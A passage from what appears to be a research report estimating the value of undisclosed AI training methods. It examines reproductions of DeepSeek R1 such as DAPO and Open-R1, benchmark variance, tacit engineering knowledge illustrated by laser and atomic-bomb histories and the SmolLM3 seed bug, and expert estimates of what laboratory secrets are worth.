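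Extrapolation works better over small increases in compute. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the score at 100,000. But that extrapolation only doubles the compute, while the historical reconstruction multiplies it by tens of thousands.

Finally, testing components one at a time assumes that none of them depends on a component outsiders don't know about. The Qwen answers that hurt Olmo 3 in fine-tuning became useful only because the team knew another way to use them. If a closed laboratory had kept that other use secret, outsiders running ablations would have concluded that the answers were worthless.

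The method therefore gives a list of possible explanations but not a bound. Most of the architectural changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than 2× in compute, and less in combination, so a few undisclosed changes of the same kind would probably not produce a large lead. But a single method whose benefit grows with scale could produce one. If a method saved 1.1× at $10^{18}$ FLOP and its multiplier grew by 26% with every tenfold increase in compute, it would save about 7× at $10^{26}$ FLOP. An open developer testing it at the smaller scale might dismiss the 10% gain as noise.

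The more likely sources of the gap are methods that open ablations have barely tested, such as synthetic and expert-written data, the choice of tasks for reinforcement learning, and combinations of post-training stages. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, adds techniques that let models handle long documents, though its author could not quantify their value. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, sees signs that reinforcement learning, new forms of attention and the Muon optimiser now contribute more than algorithmic changes did a few years ago. The historical reconstruction stops in 2023, so it does not cover these recent gains.

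Guessing the missing values would not make the list a measurement, because different guesses can give the same total. For example, the forum post suggests that matching GPT-2 costs about 600 times less than it did in 2019 because of gains of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software optimisation and 8× from better data. These multiply to 600, but so would 4× from algorithms and 10× from data, with the other two unchanged. For a closed model, outsiders do not know the total either.

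## Independent attempts to reproduce published recipes

If a developer's report contains everything needed to train its model, another team with similar resources should be able to follow it and get a similar score. A lower score may show how much the report leaves out. In the best-documented example, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the algorithm in DeepSeek's R1 report to a base model that DeepSeek had also used. The resulting model scored 30 on a maths test where DeepSeek had reported 47. Within two months of the report's release, the team had changed the recipe and reached 50. Any omissions from the report therefore delayed the team by two months at most, though it was working with a much smaller model than R1.

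### Rerunning, rebuilding and matching

"Reproduction" can mean rerunning a recipe, rebuilding it, or matching its result. A team reruns a recipe when it uses the developer's own code and data. This can confirm the developer's results, but it does not test the written report, because the code fills in whatever the report omits. A team rebuilds a recipe when it works from the written description and supplies the missing code and data itself. A team matches a result when it reaches the same result by any method. For example, Microsoft AI (2026) trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, without distilling other companies' models, and the model scored 97.0% on the AIME 2025 maths problems. Microsoft evidently has a good recipe of its own, but this score does not test anyone else's report.

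The only way to test whether a written recipe is complete is to try to rebuild the model from it. DeepSeek's January 2025 report suits such a test because it gave only part of what is needed to repeat the method. DeepSeek named the algorithm, GRPO, and explained that it rewarded the model for correct answers in the right format. But Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) noted in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* that DeepSeek had not released its training data or configurations.

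A revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the cost and many of the settings. Turning the V3 base model into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Most of that went to R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, which ran on 512 chips for a little over eight days.

A large company could afford that, yet none of the reinforcement learning projects that Zhang and colleagues list starts from V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They start from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Perhaps few teams saw much to gain from rebuilding a model whose weights they could download. The projects mostly tried to match the smaller models in DeepSeek's report, which DeepSeek had made by distilling R1 or by applying R1-Zero's reinforcement learning to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B.

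### Open-R1 and the distilled models

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started its Open-R1 project about a week after R1 came out. *Open R1* (2025) sets out three steps: rebuild the distilled models, rebuild R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and take a base model through the whole pipeline. On 26 May 2025, four months after R1's release, the company announced that it had completed the first step. Its list of announcements does not record the completion of the other two.

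DeepSeek had not released the 800,000 examples behind its distilled models, so Hugging Face used R1 to generate new ones. This required some engineering because R1's answers averaged about 6,000 tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Open-R1* update from the first week, 16 chips could handle only eight requests at a time, while 32 chips could handle 32.

Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B* page reports that the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips, making five passes through 350,000 examples. That is 1.75 million examples counting repeats, within the 1.6 to 2.4 million implied by DeepSeek's settings.

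| Benchmark | Hugging Face's rebuild | DeepSeek's model, tested by Hugging Face | DeepSeek's model, as DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 52.7 | 51.3 | 55.5 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 89.0 | 93.5 | 92.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.8 | 52.4 | 49.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 39.4 | 37.4 | 37.6 |

On AIME, the rebuild is 2.8 points behind DeepSeek's published figure but 1.4 points ahead of DeepSeek's model when Hugging Face tests both. For a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family, Hugging Face measured an AIME score seven points below DeepSeek's. A team that compares its own result with a published score can therefore find a shortfall that comes only from differences in testing.

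Other teams had similar success reproducing the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, which DeepSeek reported at 72.6 on AIME 2024. Zhang and colleagues list Light-R1 at 73.0, trained on fewer than 80,000 examples, and OpenThoughts at 68.0, trained on 114,000. The distillation recipe therefore seems fairly complete. These projects did not test the reinforcement learning that produced R1's reasoning, because they trained on examples generated by R1.

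### How DAPO closed a 17-point shortfall

The ByteDance and Tsinghua team tested that part of the recipe. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, 16 in this case. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. The clip ratio limits how far each update can move a token's probability.

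*DAPO* (2025), published on 17 March, describes the team's first run and the changes it then added one after another.

| Recipe | Effect of the change | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic GRPO | – | 30 |
| + ignore answers that hit the length limit | Sound but unfinished reasoning no longer counts as wrong | 36 |
| + raise the upper clip ratio from 0.2 to 0.28 | Unlikely tokens can become likely faster | 38 |
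| + penalise length gradually | The penalty grows over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit | 41 |
| + weight all tokens equally | Tokens in long answers no longer count for less | 42 |
| + replace problems with all answers right or all wrong | Every problem in a batch has something to teach | 50 |
| DeepSeek's result from the same base model | – | 47 |

The last change follows from the formula, because if all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The size of each gain depends on the order in which the team added the changes.

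The DAPO team suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of its report, and cited seven other works that reported similar trouble. DeepSeek's revised report partly supports this suspicion. It gives a clip ratio of 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning and says that the ratio "plays a crucial role in training". Before the clip takes effect, a token with a 1% probability can rise to 1.2% at a ratio of 0.2, to 1.28% at 0.28, and to 11% at 10. The DAPO team had independently raised the ratio too, but by much less. However, the revised report gives no clip ratio for the 32-billion-parameter run that scored 47, so the setting may not explain this shortfall.

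The two changes that deal with overlong answers contributed nine of the 20 points. DeepSeek may not have needed them, because it allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, while the DAPO recipe limited them to 20,480. If so, part of the shortfall came from the tighter limit on answer length, not from a technique that DeepSeek did not publish.

The final score of 50 matches DeepSeek's result without reproducing its method, because by then the team was using its own algorithm. A team with 17,000 maths problems and public methods could therefore reach DeepSeek's result, but the score doesn't show which changes DeepSeek had made. *SRPO* (2025) reached the same 50.0 a month later with another variant of GRPO that trained on maths first and then added coding.

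A team could now test more precisely how much the settings disclosed in DeepSeek's revised report matter, by repeating the basic GRPO run with those settings and measuring how many of the 17 points it recovers.

### Pretraining and frontier-scale models

Reproducing a pretraining recipe costs far more. The clearest large example is still OPT-175B, Meta's reproduction of GPT-3. It was an easier test than reproducing R1 because OpenAI had published GPT-3's settings.

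Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, studied pretraining at a much smaller scale. They drew on a public competition to train a GPT-2 model as fast as possible, where each new record is published with its code. For 19 of these records, they gave an AI agent the previous record's code and asked it to produce the next improvement. Some agents also got hints, ranging from pseudocode to a paper-style description. The reasoning models of mid-2025 struggled even with detailed hints.

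This setup has an advantage over the R1 rebuilds, because the researchers know exactly what the missing improvement is. If the old record took $t_0$ minutes, the new record $t_1$ and the rebuild $t$, the share of the improvement recovered is

$$\frac{t_0 - t}{t_0 - t_1}$$

If one record took ten minutes and the next took eight, a rebuild that takes nine recovers half of the improvement. Comparing this share across types of hint would show how much more a reader learns from pseudocode than from prose. But the share also depends on the reader's skill, and AI agents have become much better at this kind of work since 2025. *ReproAgent* (2026), a system that writes code from research papers, averaged 39.7 out of 100 on the 20 papers in the PaperBench benchmark. Without results from skilled people on the same papers, it is unclear whether such a score reflects incomplete papers or a weak agent.

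The newest attempts involve Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot published its weights, a technical report and three pieces of training software on 27 July 2026, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot described how it collected its training data but did not release the data. A GitHub project, also called *Kimi K3*, implements the report's architecture, pretraining and post-training. Its code can run a 20-million-parameter model, about 140,000 times smaller than Kimi K3, on a laptop, but training on a cluster is outside the project's scope. The report was evidently detailed enough to write working code from. Testing whether that code would produce a model as good as Kimi K3 would take a frontier-scale budget.

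| Attempt | Kind | Scale and published cost | Result | Time after the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Rebuild | 175 billion parameters, $1.7 million | About 2 points below GPT-3 | 23 months |
| TinyZero | Small-scale rebuild | 3 billion parameters, under $30 | Showed R1-Zero's self-correction | 2 weeks |
| DAPO, first run | Rebuild | 32 billion parameters | 30 against 47 | Under 2 months |
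| DAPO, final run | Match | 32 billion parameters | 50 against 47 | 2 months |
| SRPO | Match | 32 billion parameters | 50 against 47 | 3 months |
| OpenR1-Distill-7B | Rebuild | 7 billion parameters, 8 chips | 52.7 against 51.3 | 4 months |
| Kimi K3 on GitHub | Rebuild of the code | 20 million parameters, a laptop | No comparable score | Under 5 months |

### Turning a shortfall into a measure

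A shortfall in benchmark points is easy to calculate but hard to compare with other estimates. To express it as a compute multiplier, the rebuilding team would keep adding compute until it reached the developer's score. With $K_{\text{report}}$ for what a reader can learn from the report and other public sources, and $K_{\text{dev}}$ for what the developer knows, the multiplier $m$ satisfies

$$f(mC, K_{\text{report}}, D, T) = f(C, K_{\text{dev}}, D, T)$$

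For DAPO's first run, $m$ may not exist, because the score may level off below 47 however much compute is used. The team found that under basic GRPO the model's answers to a problem soon became nearly identical, which leaves little for further training to improve. In that case more compute could not make up the difference, as with the precision fix that Khatri and colleagues tested. Time is a more practical measure here. The missing knowledge was worth less than two months to this team, including the time to set up its first run.

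Either conversion assumes that missing knowledge caused the shortfall. The table lists other possible causes and how far each could explain DAPO's first run.

| Other explanation | How to check it | DAPO's first run |
|---|---|---|
| Less compute | Train for longer | Possible, since the limit on answer length was probably lower |
| Different starting model | Use the developer's | Ruled out, as both used Qwen2.5-32B |
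| Different training data | Swap the data | Unlikely to be decisive, as the team later reached 50 with its own data |
| Evaluation noise | Average many attempts | Far too small to explain 17 points |
| Contaminated benchmark | Test on newer questions | Unlikely, as any leak into the starting model helped both |
| Less effort | Let several teams tune the recipe | Possible, as this was an initial run |

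Whether a published recipe appears complete can depend on the starting model. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) applied both GRPO and DAPO to a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. On AIME 2025, averaged over nine limits on the number of attempts, GRPO scored 51.8 and DAPO 52.2. DAPO's changes to GRPO, which had added 20 points on a raw base model, added only 0.4 points on a model that had already learned to reason from R1. A team that rebuilt R1's reinforcement learning from a distilled model could therefore conclude that the R1 report was complete.

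How far a reproduction falls short also depends on how much work the team puts into it. Zhang and colleagues list an earlier 7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face's Open-R1 project at 36.7 on AIME 2024, 18.8 points below DeepSeek's published figure. The May version is only 2.8 points below it, after the team changed the starting model, collected more data and tuned the settings.

Test questions in the training data can make a reproduction look worse or better than it is. DeepSeek removed about six million maths texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases. If the original model trained on paraphrased test questions, it gets a score that a rebuild without them cannot match. The rebuild may also have trained on test questions, which would hide a real shortfall. Zhang and colleagues found that only two of the distillation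 projects they reviewed explicitly described proper checks for contamination, and that part of MATH-500 had leaked into several of the public datasets.

### How much scores vary by chance

AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation on small tests like AIME ranged from 5 to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters moved its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, moved scores by up to 15 points.

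Averaging $n$ attempts divides the random part of the error by $\sqrt{n}$. The DAPO team averaged 32, which would reduce a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points to between 0.9 and 2.7. The 17-point shortfall is much larger than that. DAPO's final three-point lead is less certain, because the standard error of the difference is between 1.1 and 3.2 points if DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts, as its revised report describes for AIME. The two teams also used different temperatures, which averaging does not correct.

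Eight attempts are still too few to measure small differences reliably. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 scored between 67.9 and 71.7 on AIME 2024 across three seeds, even though each score averaged eight attempts. Its average over four maths tests varied by only 1.3 points, so averaging over more tests helps.

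Testing a model repeatedly does not remove the randomness of training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model three times with the same recipe and getting scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That spread was larger than the effect of any change the paper made to the data or recipe. In the low-scoring run, the model often failed to write its answer on the line that the grading software read. A team that trained only once and got the low score by chance might have wrongly concluded that the published recipe was missing a detail.

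### Failures that nobody publishes

Teams that fail to reproduce a result have little reason to write it up. Zhang and colleagues' list of reinforcement learning projects covers only "competitive" replications, so it leaves out teams that got poor results. Hugging Face's second and third steps would have been more informative than the first, but the project stopped publishing updates without reporting scores for them.

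Publishing only the best reproduction can hide a shortfall altogether. Suppose five equally capable teams follow the same report, and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, as in the three fine-tuning runs. If only the best team publishes, its score will be about five points above the average of the five. If the report leaves out details worth five points, the published reproduction will on average appear to match the original.

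Papers that introduce a new method have the opposite bias. The DAPO team published its 30-point run as the baseline for an improved algorithm, and a weak baseline makes an improvement look larger. Nothing suggests that the team deliberately weakened its baseline, but it had more reason to tune the final recipe. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that such comparisons are often misleading. When they retested reinforcement learning methods applied to DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gains on AIME 2024 fell within the original model's random variation. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which another group trained from a base model, was an exception and consistently performed well.

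To get an unbiased estimate, several teams would need to register their attempts in advance, publish every run, and test the developer's model on the same software as their own models.

### What a rebuild of R1 says about closed laboratories

A closed laboratory that publishes no recipe gives outsiders nothing to rebuild. Reproductions of R1 measure what DeepSeek knew beyond its report, which is only part of the distance between a closed laboratory and someone who works from public sources. If all the multipliers apply at the same amount of compute,

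$$\log m_{\text{closed, public}} = \log m_{\text{closed, DeepSeek}} + \log m_{\text{DeepSeek, public}}$$

The R1 projects provide evidence only about the last term. For reinforcement learning on maths with a 32-billion-parameter model, that term was probably close to zero by March 2025, because the DAPO team had released its code and data. The projects do not show how large the closed laboratories' advantage over DeepSeek was.

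The projects show that skilled teams can quickly fill in the details once they have the outline of a method. This is relevant to closed laboratories because outlines of their methods leak through former employees, product behaviour and other companies' papers. DeepSeek itself followed o1 within about four months, with much less information than the R1 rebuilds had. But the rebuilds covered only one stage of training, on problems whose answers a computer can check, and at a small fraction of frontier scale. A closed laboratory's recipe may depend on many stages that have to work together, and a team without the necessary practice can fail even with a complete description.

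A closed laboratory could allow a direct test by describing one of its retired models in a report as detailed as DeepSeek's. Outside teams with enough compute could try to rebuild the model, and the laboratory could then tell them which missing details had hindered them.

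## Engineering knowledge that written recipes do not carry

A team with a complete published recipe, the same data and enough chips can still train a worse model than the recipe's developer because the team's engineers have less practice. Open developers' accounts of their own training runs show that this practical skill matters, but they provide much less evidence that closed laboratories have more of it than the best open developers.

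### What makes knowledge tacit

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of skill tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". Cyclists keep their balance without being able to explain how. Medical students can memorise the symptoms of a disease, but they cannot use the list until they have practised at the bedside. Polanyi accepted that researchers can describe parts of a skill, for example by filming and analysing someone's movements, but a learner who has mastered each movement still has to discover how to combine them.

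In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins separates knowledge that people merely haven't written down from knowledge that is hard to write down. He calls the first kind "relational". It stays tacit because someone is keeping a secret, or because an expert doesn't realise what a beginner needs to hear. The second kind includes "somatic" knowledge, which is bodily skill, and "collective" knowledge, which people absorb by belonging to a group. A master baker's sense of how much loaves may vary is collective, and Collins sees no way to spell it out with what we know today.

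Training a language model takes little bodily skill, so relational and collective knowledge matter most. Open developers could get relational knowledge from a better report or a leak, but they would have to gain collective knowledge by working alongside people who have it or through long practice.

### Building a laser from written instructions

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how seven British laboratories learned to build one. The device cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Success was also easy to judge because the laser either worked or failed.

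Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from people who had all the details but had never built the device.

Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* reports that the documents for building a laser left out how short one wire had to be. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire from it to the top electrode too long. The wire then had too much inductance (opposition to changes in current) for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

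Written details could also mislead. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to machine them very precisely. A British team found this impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Two other teams built working lasers with cruder electrodes. One filed the shape roughly from templates, and the other, an American team, used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

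Better documents might have prevented many of these failures. Collins later concluded that much of the knowledge the builders lacked was relational, and some laboratories had deliberately told visitors only what they asked about. Direct contact wasn't always necessary, since a British and a French laboratory built a more advanced version at most six months after the Canadians, apparently through their own work. Pinch (2013) questions whether some of Collins's examples support the conclusions Collins draws from them.

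### Copying the atomic bomb

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) applied the same idea to a much larger project. The version in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on the history of the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, the later spread of nuclear weapons, and interviews with nearly fifty current and former weapons laboratory staff.

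The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full support, still took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. In Britain, more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos helped write a manual from memory, but the British bomb still took five years and ended up with a different design. The returning scientists knew the work they had done themselves, but none knew how to make crucibles for molten plutonium.

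These delays do not measure the value of skill, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this problem. It is similarly hard to separate the time an AI developer spends obtaining chips from the time it spends finding a method.

The interviews are more relevant to model training. Weapons designers predicted explosions with programs of up to a million lines, and considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25% of it. They used their judgement to decide which approximations to trust. A new designer took about five years to become useful. One designer tried to write this judgement down in a classified textbook and found it impossible.

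The designers may have exaggerated the importance of judgement, because it gave them an argument against a ban on nuclear tests. Most had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a cruder bomb might require less skill. If model training is similar, experience matters most in the largest runs, which developers cannot rehearse at full scale.

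### Where training a model takes judgement

A model's loss normally falls smoothly during training, but sometimes it suddenly jumps. Engineers then have to decide whether to wait for it to recover or to go back to an earlier checkpoint and change something, such as the learning rate. Waiting too long wastes compute, and so does stopping a run that would have recovered.

Hardware failures require similar decisions. Meta published the logbook of its OPT-175B run, which used about 1,000 chips and needed at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, estimates that the job was running 51.7% to 58.9% of the time. Training therefore took 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as it would have without interruptions. Two years later, Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 chips and had 419 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Automated systems handled about 99% of them, so software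 had taken over much of the work that engineers did by hand in 2022.

Engineers also have to decide which small experiments to trust, because ablation results can change with scale. A talk about OPT-175B at @Scale, an engineering conference, covered the limits of applying small-scale results to large runs. An engineer who has seen many results change with scale may have a better idea of which ones will hold.

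Some knowledge about data is easy to write down. *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of course slides from Argonne National Laboratory, advises deciding at the start how to pack documents together, because packing affects the loss. It also warns that converting 2 trillion tokens a second time could use up a project's whole allocation of computer time. Judging whether a new source of text will improve a model is harder to reduce to rules.

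*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) lists five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on in person. The last column of the table gives a possible example of each from model training.

| Kind | Why documents leave it out | Possible example in training |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it secret or has no space to report it | The mix of subjects in the data |
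| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise the learner needs it | How to set random seeds across chips |
| Ostensive | Showing works where words and pictures don't | Which loss spikes look dangerous |
| Unrecognised | The expert doesn't know it matters | A default setting in the team's own software |
| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how | A feel for which small result will hold at scale |

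Public logbooks record some of this knowledge. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists several, starting with experiments from 2021, and recommends them as one of the best ways to learn about unstable training. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, publishes its experiments as they run, including the failures.

### A trillion tokens lost to a random seed

In July 2025, Hugging Face released SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. In the announcement, *SmolLM3* (2025), the team offered to share "exactly how we built it". Less than four months later, the company acknowledged in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) that published reports show only what worked. They leave out the loss spikes and late-night debugging, and the SmolLM3 announcement left out a bug that had forced the team to start again.

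*Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) reports that after 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens, the model was performing worse than the team expected. The team traced the problem to tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's weights across several chips. Each chip fills its share with random numbers before training starts. The software had given every chip the same random seed, so the shares received the same sequence of random numbers when they should have been different.

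The team fixed the fault by adding each chip's number to the seed, which takes one short line of code. But the fault had affected the model's starting values, so they had to restart the whole run. The lost trillion tokens added about 9% to the compute for the final run. If nobody had noticed the fault, the model could have been permanently weaker.

Earlier, training kept slowing down because the data loader, the software that feeds data to the chips, was building an index that grew as training went on. The team solved this by switching to a different loader. Dobson reports in *What training a world-class LLM looks like* that experiments and debugging together used more than 160,000 GPU-hours, over half as many as the final run.

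One sentence is now enough to warn other teams about the seed, so that knowledge was relational. It is harder to explain how to recognise that a model is slightly worse than it should be. Recognising this requires a good idea of how well the model should be doing at that point in training.

### The case that recipes are not enough

A recipe underdetermines a model if competent teams can follow it and get models of different quality. Applied to closed laboratories, the argument has five premises:

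1. Developers write down the choices that they noticed and thought worth reporting.
2. The finished model also depends on other choices, such as how to set the seeds or when to restart after a spike.
3. Some of these choices substantially affect performance or cost.
4. Newcomers cannot cheaply discover all the right choices, because some mistakes become visible only in large or long runs.
5. Engineers at closed laboratories have learned more of the right choices than engineers at open developers.

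SmolLM3 supports the first three premises. It partly supports the fourth, since the fault went unnoticed for a trillion tokens, although a test of the seeds could have caught it earlier. If the first four premises are true, a written recipe is not enough, but this applies to any two teams. Tacit knowledge adds to the gap between closed and open developers only if the fifth premise is also true.

The fifth premise is doubtful for the strongest open developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot have each trained several generations of large models, so their engineers must have dealt with many loss spikes and failures. Cottier found engineering skill to be a significant obstacle to copying GPT-3, but far fewer people had trained models of that size in 2022. Closed laboratories run many more experiments, which should give their staff more practice, but how much this helps is unknown. The fifth premise is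 much more plausible for a university group working only from public recipes.

Engineers also take their skill with them when they change jobs. Four of the 12 transfers of knowledge in Collins's laser study involved people moving to another laboratory for a long period. In the sapphire study, a Moscow group had reported for about 20 years that sapphire crystals vibrate for an exceptionally long time, and Western laboratories could not reproduce the measurement. A Glasgow group succeeded in 1999, after a Moscow physicist had worked in its laboratory twice. A member of the Glasgow group then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian colleague present.

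Hiring one person may still bring only part of a recipe, as happened in Britain's bomb project. A researcher who designed rewards for reinforcement learning may know little about keeping a large cluster running. Hiring also narrows the gap only when people move from closed laboratories to open developers. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so their move spread know-how from one closed laboratory to another.

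Engineers can use the skill built into code without learning it themselves. A team that uses Hugging Face's corrected software gets the right seeds even if it has never heard of the bug. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes how one researcher used an open recipe to reproduce the main stages of post-training on a single machine in weeks. A frontier run is much larger, however, and its engineers may have to change the software in ways its developers never tested. Iraq's nuclear programme, which MacKenzie and Spinardi also studied, bought advanced equipment and obtained weapons-related computer programs, but a lack of skilled staff still held it back.

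AI agents now do some of the engineering. An agent can monitor a run around the clock, compare its logs with public ones and test possible causes of a fault, so an inexperienced team may need fewer experts. Engineers who delegate this work also have to write down more of what they know, which makes that knowledge easier to copy. But closed laboratories can give their agents private logs from years of failed runs. Agents could therefore narrow the gap in general engineering skill while widening the gap in knowledge specific to the largest runs.

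### How tacit knowledge affects each measurement

None of the measurements isolates tacit knowledge, and some are designed in ways that remove it.

| Measurement | How tacit knowledge could show up | How it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency checklist | It does not show up | A developer can earn every point without passing on any skill |
| Comparison at equal compute | A skilled team's model scores higher than its compute predicts | Better data and teacher models have the same effect, and wasted compute is usually not counted |
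| Months of delay | A less experienced team takes longer to experiment and train | Waiting for chips causes the same delay |
| Ablation | A skilled team gets more out of a difficult component | The same team usually trains both versions, so its general skill cancels out |
| Reproduction from a report | An outside team scores lower than the developer | Experienced teams fill in missing details, and failed attempts often go unpublished |
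| Expert judgement | Experts can describe skills they know they have | They may not know which of their habits matter |

Comparisons at equal compute miss a particularly large part of engineering skill because the usual formula for training compute counts only the final run. For SmolLM3, it includes the final run's 11 trillion tokens but not the trillion that the team discarded. For OPT-175B, it leaves out the time when the chips were not training. A laboratory that avoids such waste can train models sooner and more cheaply, but its compute multiplier does not improve.

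A controlled experiment could measure more of this skill. Several teams would receive the same report, data and computing budget. Some would also get help from an engineer who had worked on the original model, and the others from an equally experienced engineer who had not, so that the comparison measured knowledge of that recipe rather than general ability. If the teams with the original engineer needed 1.1 times the developer's compute to match its model, and the other teams needed 1.5 times, the original engineer's unwritten knowledge would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of $1.5/1.1$, or about 1.4.

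## Asking experts what undisclosed techniques are worth

One way to value undisclosed methods is to ask employees of closed laboratories, who have seen what outsiders can only infer. Nobody seems to have published a proper survey. Individuals have published estimates ranging from two and a half months of foresight to a hundredfold advantage in compute. These estimates differ mainly because they refer to different quantities.

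### The crystal-ball estimate

The most explicit figure comes from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In a post from May 2026, Buck and Anders compare two ways for Shlegeris, who works outside the AI companies, to learn more. One is to join a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and see the private information its employees normally get. The other is a crystal ball that shows everything Shlegeris would know $n$ months from now. If $V(n)$ is the value of that foresight and $V_p$ is the value of the private information, the estimate is the $n$ at which

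$$V(n) = V_p$$

Shlegeris's median guess is 2.5 months, similar to the median view among company staff Shlegeris asked in informal conversations. Shlegeris did not publish the sample size or the spread of answers, and would like someone to do a proper survey.

The 2.5 months is the amount of foresight that would be worth as much to a researcher as a company's secrets, not the time until those secrets get out. A laboratory might keep a method secret for five years, and three months of foresight could still be worth more if enough useful news came from elsewhere in that time. The figure also depends on the pace of progress. If a month of news is worth 4 points to a researcher and a company's secrets are worth 10, the answer is 2.5 months. If progress speeds up and a month of news becomes worth 8 points, the same secrets are worth only 1.25 months.

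The question also measures the value of information by how much it helps make AI go well, rather than by how much it would improve a model. By that standard, Buck and Anders rank knowledge of companies' safety methods highest, and think algorithms and architecture have historically mattered least. A safety researcher might learn almost nothing from a trick that halved the cost of training. Buck Shlegeris also already hears a lot of news and rumours from people at the companies. An open developer without those contacts would learn more from the same access.

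Buck and Anders say that AI companies don't have much "secret sauce". One of their main reasons is that open-weight models are not far behind, despite having less compute and worse data. Their view therefore depends partly on benchmark lags like the four months that Epoch AI reported, so the similarity between the two figures doesn't independently confirm either one.

### Forecasts that secrets are worth far more

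Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in Situational Awareness (2024) that algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more within a few years than a cluster of chips 10 or 100 times larger. The prediction mostly concerned methods that laboratories were still developing. Aschenbrenner assumed that better algorithms would keep raising efficiency by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2×. At that rate, a lead of $t$ years multiplies effective compute by

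$$10^{0.5t}$$

A 10× advantage therefore requires a lead of two years, and a 100× advantage requires four. Aschenbrenner thought American laboratories could build such leads only if they protected their secrets much better. Otherwise, he expected key breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

Aschenbrenner also expected open models to fall much further behind as laboratories stopped publishing. More than two years later, they still trail by only months. This counts against his forecast, but it is weaker evidence about the value of secrets, because he made an exception for secrets that leaked immediately. The gap could have stayed small because the secrets were worth little, because they leaked, or because rivals found or distilled equivalents. The forecast is hard to test without knowing which happened.

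*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, cites evidence that better algorithms made training about three times as efficient each year from 2012 to 2023. This figure measures software progress across the whole field, and laboratories published most of the methods behind it, so it is not an estimate of what undisclosed techniques are worth. The RAND team explicitly does not quantify the impact of stealing any particular insight. It consulted 20 experts around a workshop in May 2025, but mainly about which attacks were feasible and which defences would work.

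The RAND team explains why a secret's value varies. Some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon someone else finds them or something better replaces them. A stolen training recipe is also worth little to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use it.

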